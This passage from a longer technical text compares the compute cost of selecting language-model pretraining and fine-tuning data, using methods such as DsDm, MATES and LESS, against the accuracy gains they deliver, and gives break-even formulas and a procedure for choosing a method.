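|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the regression | 75 | 4.05 × 10¹⁹ | 6.8% |
| Test it on new mixtures | 10 | 0.54 × 10¹⁹ | 0.9% |
| Compare the chosen and natural mixtures with 100 million parameters | 2 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0% |
| Total | 87 | 5.79 × 10¹⁹ | 9.7% |

At the A100 speed assumed earlier, this takes about 130 GPU-hours, compared with 1,330 for the final model, though small models usually run less efficiently. If the regression ranks the ten new mixtures badly, it needs more runs or fewer sources. If it ranks them well but the chosen mixture does no better at 100 million parameters, the proxies are probably too small, or the learning rate is distorting the comparison. Merging some sources would then free compute for larger proxies.

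## Whether the selection repays its cost

Choosing training data well can reduce the compute needed to reach a given accuracy, but choosing it also takes compute. *DsDm* (2024) reports both the gain from a selection and the compute used to make it, in enough detail to compare them.

### What the selected text gained

The candidate pool was C4, a collection of web pages cut into 217 million chunks of 1,024 tokens. The researchers computed the weights with TRAK, using the gradients of four language models with 125 million parameters each.

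The first experiments selected data for one task at a time. The tasks were SQuAD, LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage), Jeopardy (quiz-show trivia) and CS-Algorithms (short puzzles such as checking whether brackets match). On each task, a 125-million-parameter model trained on the selected text matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random text with ten times the compute. Stricter selections worked better, even though the model then trained on the same text several times.

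A general-purpose model has to do well on tasks that nobody chose in advance. To test this, the researchers used SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA together as targets, trained larger models on the selected text, and measured their accuracy on 15 other benchmarks. The table shows the average result for each kind of benchmark. The last column is for a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with twice the compute.

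| Benchmarks | Random text, 1.3 billion | Selected text, 1.3 billion | Random text, 1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (3) | 54.8% | 54.4% | 56.4% |
| Language understanding (3) | 61.2% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| Reading comprehension (3) | 27.1% | 33.0% | 29.3% |
| Symbolic problems (3) | 9.0% | 9.4% | 7.2% |
| World knowledge (3) | 29.7% | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| All 15 | 36.3% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

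On average, selecting the text raised accuracy as much as doubling the compute did. But three-quarters of the gain came from three benchmarks, which test questions about news articles, questions in a conversation, and facts from Wikidata. Selection lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 44.9% to 42.3%, while doubling the compute raised it to 50.1%. The reading benchmarks also resemble SQuAD, which was one of the targets. Without the reading benchmarks, selection raised the average from 38.7% to 39.7%, about half the gain from doubling the compute.

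In tests with 760-million-parameter models, those trained on text selected for LAMBADA alone did worse on world knowledge than those trained on random text. Selecting text for all three targets gave the best overall accuracy.

The researchers also tried two filters based on text similarity. One is a classifier trained to tell the target text from ordinary web pages. The other, DSIR, samples pages so that their short word sequences match those of the target. With Wikipedia, books and other fairly formal text as the target, the 1.3-billion-parameter models averaged 35.6% with the classifier and 35.2% with DSIR, slightly below random selection. The filters also did no better than random selection when given the same three tasks as targets, so the choice of targets doesn't explain the gain from the datamodel weights.

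### What the weights cost

*DsDm* measures compute in forward-and-backward passes, each of which runs one chunk through a proxy model and computes a gradient. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, a pass takes about 7.7 × 10¹¹ FLOPs.

| Step | Passes | FLOPs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train four proxies on 82 million chunks each | 328 million | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 27% |
| Compute gradients for 217 million chunks on each proxy | 868 million | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 73% |
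| Compute gradients for the target examples | 30,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Under 0.01% |
| Total | 1.2 billion | 9.2 × 10²⁰ | |

Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on the selected data took 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 4.0 × 10²⁰ to reach the same average accuracy on random text, so selection saved 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs of training. But selecting the data took 9.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, 4.6 times as much as training on it, which brought the total to 11.2 × 10²⁰.

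Each proxy has only a tenth of the large model's parameters, but the proxies needed 1.2 billion passes, 47 times the 25 million chunks the large model trained on.

*DsDm* doesn't give a break-even point, but one can calculate it from these figures. Suppose that a model trained on selected text does as well as one trained on random text with M times the compute. For a training run that takes B FLOPs, selection then saves (M − 1)B. If selection takes S FLOPs, it repays its cost when

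B > S/(M − 1)

With S fixed at 9.2 × 10²⁰ and 20 training tokens per parameter, the break-even points are:

| Compute multiplier M | Training budget in FLOPs | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 billion |
| 1.5 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 3.9 billion |
| 1.2 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 6.2 billion |
| 1.1 | 9.2 × 10²¹ | 8.8 billion |

The first row assumes that the twofold gain holds for a model more than twice as large as any the researchers trained on selected text. It may not, because larger models need more of the pool, which leaves less room for selection. The 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 12% of C4, but a 2.8-billion-parameter model would need 25%, and an 11-billion-parameter model would need all of it. Repeating the best text can delay this problem, but each repetition helps less. Enlarging the pool so that the model still uses 12% of it would make scoring take more compute and move the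 break-even point to about 4.7 billion parameters.

The best selection also seems to become less strict as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured this for a method that ranks documents by how well they match the target tasks. The best share to keep grew as compute^0.14 in one pool and compute^0.25 in another. At 10²³ FLOPs, the predicted best shares are the top 10% and the top 30%, respectively. A selection that keeps more of the pool differs less from a random one, so its advantage is probably smaller.

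Retraining would have taken about 70 times as much compute as the TRAK weights did. Training one of the 125-million-parameter proxies took 6.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so training 1,000 of them on random subsets would take 6.3 × 10²². Even with a twofold gain, that would save more compute than it used only for models with more than 23 billion parameters. Shorter runs of 2.5 billion tokens would reduce the total to 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, but each run would include only about 1% of the pool, so a typical chunk would appear in about 11 of the 1,000 runs.

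### Reusing gradients and training larger models

*DsDm* gives two reasons why the compute needed for selection is less of a problem than it looks. First, the gradients can be stored and reused with almost no extra compute. Second, a 125-million-parameter proxy needs very little compute compared with the models that companies were training in 2024. A gradient for a model with 3 billion to 175 billion parameters takes 24 to 1,400 times as much compute as one for the proxy.

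Each additional 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text saves another 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so it takes five models to recover the compute used for selection. The training examples' gradients can also be reused, so selecting data for a new task requires computing only the gradients of the new target examples. Storing 14 terabytes of gradients per proxy is inconvenient but much cheaper than computing them again.

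Stored scores can become outdated. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking them again when the model, target, pool or stage of training changes. It describes an experiment from *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) that reused stored gradients after 40 further training steps. The old and new rankings had a correlation of at least 0.95, but the top tenth by the old gradients missed 10% to 22% of the examples in the top tenth by fresh gradients. Rankings can therefore be highly correlated over the whole pool and still differ considerably near the cut-off.

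The argument about larger models also holds if the gain persists. Suppose the pool grows with the model so that each model trains on 12% of it. A 7-billion-parameter model would then need a compute multiplier of 1.65 to recover the compute used for selection in the first training run, and a 70-billion-parameter model would need only 1.06. Even a small gain would therefore justify the selection for a very large model, but *DsDm* contains no evidence about models of that size.

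The researchers didn't try to minimize the compute used for selection, and didn't test whether fewer than four proxies, or less training for each, would be enough. Using one proxy would cut the compute to 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and, if the selection stayed equally good, lower the break-even point to 1.4 billion parameters. That is a big assumption, because TRAK's scores vary a lot between models.

### Counting selection in the budget

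Most comparisons of selection methods give every method the same training compute and leave out the compute used for selection. These comparisons show which data is better but not whether selecting it was worth the compute. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, counted both kinds of compute for fine-tuning. They trained more than 600 models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on instruction data and tested them on exam questions, reasoning problems and instruction-following tasks.

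They compared random selection with four ways of scoring the pool. BM25 counts words shared with the target examples. The embedding method compares numerical summaries of the texts, produced by a small model. The perplexity method measures how surprising each text is to a language model fine-tuned on the target. LESS compares gradients and takes the most compute. The table gives the compute for scoring as a share of the compute for fine-tuning once on the full pool of about 100 million tokens, calculated from their FLOP counts.

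| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Embeddings | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 33% | 17% | 3% |
| LESS | 176% | 94% | 16% |

When Yin and Rush counted only training compute, LESS gave the best results. When they also counted the compute used for selection, BM25 and embeddings were better for the 7-billion-parameter models and usually for the 13-billion-parameter ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring the pool with LESS takes more compute than training on all of it. Perplexity and LESS were better only at 70 billion parameters, where a 7-billion-parameter model still scored the data. From curves fitted to their results, Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model must be about five times as large as the scoring model for perplexity to be worthwhile, and ten times as large for gradient-based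 selection.

With a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, LESS had to spread the compute used for selection over 10 target tasks to match the best results for the same compute, and over 20 to beat them.

The tenfold rule doesn't carry over to pretraining. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in *DsDm* was about ten times the size of its proxies, and selection still took more compute than it saved. Luo and colleagues suggest that such results vary because models differ in how much they would gain from more training. Using compute for selection instead of training sacrifices little accuracy if the model has almost stopped improving, but more if it is still improving quickly.

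They also give a simple test for whether selection saves compute compared with training on the whole pool. Let t be the tokens used for training as a share of a full run, and c the cost of selection as a share of the full run's compute. Selection saves compute if

c < 1 − t

Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on all of C4 would take 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so for *DsDm* the selection share is 0.53 and the training share is 0.12. It passes the test easily, because 0.53 is less than 0.88 (1 − 0.12). But a random subset passes too, since choosing one takes almost no compute. As Luo and colleagues point out, passing the test doesn't show which model is better. The useful comparison is with random data, or with a selection method that needs less compute, at the same total compute.

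The training budget can also change which data is best. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) therefore makes the budget part of the selection problem, with a method that selects how much data to use as well as which examples. A short run might do best with a small, very clean subset that a longer run would use up.

### Predicting influence with a small model

Gradients for every chunk account for most of the cost of *DsDm*. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, avoid them by measuring influence on a small sample and training a second model to predict it for the rest. Their method works alongside the training run:

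1. Train the language model on random text for 10,000 steps.
2. Take a held-out text, train the current model on it for one step, and record how much the loss on LAMBADA falls. Repeat this for 80,000 texts, always starting from the same model.
3. Fine-tune BERT to predict the fall in loss from the text.
4. Score the pool with BERT and draw a fifth of it, favouring texts with high scores.
5. Train on the selected text for another 10,000 steps, then update BERT with 20,000 new measurements and select again.

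Without the updates, the scores would soon be out of date. One story that ranked first after 10,000 steps fell to 6,376th out of 80,000 after 20,000 steps. However, *BLISS* (2025) objects that the one-step measurement misses the cumulative effect of the selected data over a full training run.

The researchers counted selection in the total compute. For models with a billion parameters trained on 25 billion tokens of C4, they report the following averages over nine benchmarks:

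| Selection method | Total FLOPs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.7 × 10¹⁹ | 46.4% |
| DSIR | 17.7 × 10¹⁹ | 46.3% |
| Removing texts with similar meanings | 19.1 × 10¹⁹ | 47.1% |
| A cheaper version of *DsDm* | 22.0 × 10¹⁹ | 46.7% |
| Quality ratings from a language model | 37.7 × 10¹⁹ | 46.9% |
| Learned influence predictor | 20.0 × 10¹⁹ | 47.5% |

The learned predictor took 11.5% of the total compute. Even with that included, the method reached the final accuracy of random selection with 43.3% of the FLOPs, so it saved compute on its first use. Selection took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a fortieth of what it took in *DsDm*. It took less because BERT only needs a forward pass on each text, which uses about a third of the compute of a gradient, and because there is one predictor instead of four proxies.

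The gain of 1.1 percentage points could be due to chance. If the errors on the nine benchmarks are independent, the reported standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference between the two averages. That estimate is probably somewhat high because both models answered the same questions, but it also leaves out variation between training runs. Models with 410 million parameters gained 1.3 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

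The comparison with *DsDm* is not quite fair because the lower-compute version used one existing proxy and only LAMBADA as a target, while the original used four proxies and three targets. The lower-compute version's gain of 0.3 points suggests that reducing compute this way also loses much of the benefit, but the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer proxies from that of fewer targets.

LESS needed so much compute that Yu, Das and Xiong tried it only on the smaller model. It used 246 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total, compared with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for random data, and raised average accuracy by 0.1 points.

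### Influence against quality filters

Developers rarely train on raw web text, so influence-based selection has to improve on a pool already cleaned by filters that need little compute. *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on text from DCLM, a data-selection benchmark, that had already been cleaned, deduplicated and filtered by a quality classifier. Its method, Group-MATES, extends the learned predictor to pairs of texts. It lowers the score of a text that resembles one already chosen, to reduce the redundancy that the top-k rule doesn't account for.

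The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, adjusted so that guessing gives zero:

| Selection from the filtered pool | 412 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.214 | 0.295 |
| Classifier for educational value | 0.218 | 0.293 |
| Learned predictor, single texts | 0.223 | 0.303 |
| Learned predictor, pairs of texts | 0.235 | 0.307 |

The educational classifier improved world knowledge but made reading comprehension much worse, so with the larger model it did no better than random selection. Both influence predictors beat the classifier. Modelling pairs helped most with the smaller model, and its relative gain over random selection fell from 10.1% with that model to 4.2% with the larger one.

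Selection with pairs took 6.7% of the total compute for the larger model. Yu, Peng and colleagues call this negligible, but selection should still improve accuracy more than spending the same compute on extra training would. Between their two models, training compute tripled and the score with random data rose by 0.081, or about 0.05 per doubling. At that rate, spending the selection compute on training with more random data would raise the score by about 0.005, while selection raised it by 0.012. This suggests that selection was the better use of the compute, though the estimate is rough because the smaller model also trained on more tokens per parameter.

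Other comparisons are less favourable to influence. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests attribution methods on choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at every task, and in some applications simpler methods, such as classifiers based on language models, matched or beat attribution. The pretraining test uses only 200 training steps on selected data, so it may miss benefits or harms that take longer to appear.

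Selecting by raw influence can also do worse than selecting at random. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples all came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and most had prompts of similar length. Training on them gave 26.3% accuracy on GSM8K's own test, compared with 38.9% for random examples. Selecting within separate groups of the data fixed most of the problem and beat random selection. But retraining on an identical selection changed the accuracy by up to 8.9 percentage points, so a single run would be weak evidence of a small gain.

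Few selection methods need as little compute as simple filters. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that running a classifier based on a language model over 15 trillion tokens takes about 6,000 hours on H100 GPUs. FastText, a much simpler classifier that works from words and short word sequences, needs far less. Computing gradients for the same text with four 125-million-parameter proxies would take roughly 100,000 hours on the older A100, at the speed assumed earlier. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered unwanted knowledge out of a language model's training data, the most elaborate filter added only 0.83% to the training compute.

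A filter's training examples matter more than its complexity. The filters in *DsDm* selected formal text and did no better than random selection. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a fastText classifier trained to recognise instructions with answers and popular explanations from an internet forum. It outperformed a method that asks a language model whether each document is useful. The text that *DsDm* selected for SQuAD also often contained questions and answers. A filter that takes little compute may therefore be able to learn some of what influence methods find.

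Methods that don't compute influence can produce similar gains. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares texts by the neurons they activate in an existing language model. The method's average compute multipliers over other methods are between 1.27 and 2.42, counting only pretraining. It avoids gradients but uses a larger model, and running that 1.7-billion-parameter model once over all of C4 would take about 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, nearly as much as computing the TRAK weights.

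### Choosing a method

The break-even formula can be turned around to show how large a gain a method needs. If u training runs will share a selection that costs S, and each run takes B FLOPs, the required multiplier is

M = 1 + S/(uB)

For one 1.3-billion-parameter model, the selection in *DsDm* would have needed a multiplier of 5.6 to break even, but it achieved about 2. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained once on 12% of its pool, the break-even multiplier was 1.65. A learned predictor would need only about 1.02 for the same 7-billion-parameter model, if the predictor's compute grows in proportion to model size and the amount of text.

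One can then decide as follows:

1. Train small models on random data with two budgets, one twice the other, and record how much accuracy the doubling adds. Use several seeds.
2. Remove duplicates, apply a cheap filter, and train on the result. Keep the filter only if it beats random data on a broad set of tasks.
3. Calculate the multiplier that a more expensive method would need, counting only reuse that is already planned.
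4. Try that method on a small part of the pool. If doubling the compute adds g points and selection adds s points, the multiplier is about 2^(s/g).
5. Continue only if the measured multiplier is clearly above the required one, then compare the finished selection with the cheap filter at equal total compute.

In *DsDm*, both s and g were about 2 points. If noise had inflated the gain by half a point, the true multiplier would be about 1.7, and the break-even model size would rise from 2.8 billion to 3.4 billion parameters. The benefit in a pilot also tends to be larger than the benefit at full scale, because a small model can train on a stricter selection.

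| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| One small training run on a clean pool, or no reliable measure of the target task | Random data without duplicates |
| Raw web text and a general-purpose model | A cheap filter |
| A measurable target and a run of at least 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the smallest that Yu, Das and Xiong tested | A cheap filter, then a learned influence predictor |
| A fixed pool shared by many models or targets, or one run that takes several times as much compute as the scoring | Gradient-based weights, if a pilot shows that they beat a learned predictor |
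| A few dozen data sources, models that train in seconds, or an outcome without useful gradients | Retraining on random subsets |

For someone who can download another group's scores, S covers only applying them. This could make gradient-based weights worthwhile even for a small model, as long as the scores were computed on the same pool and for a suitable target. Computing the scores in the first place is still justified only if enough people use them.
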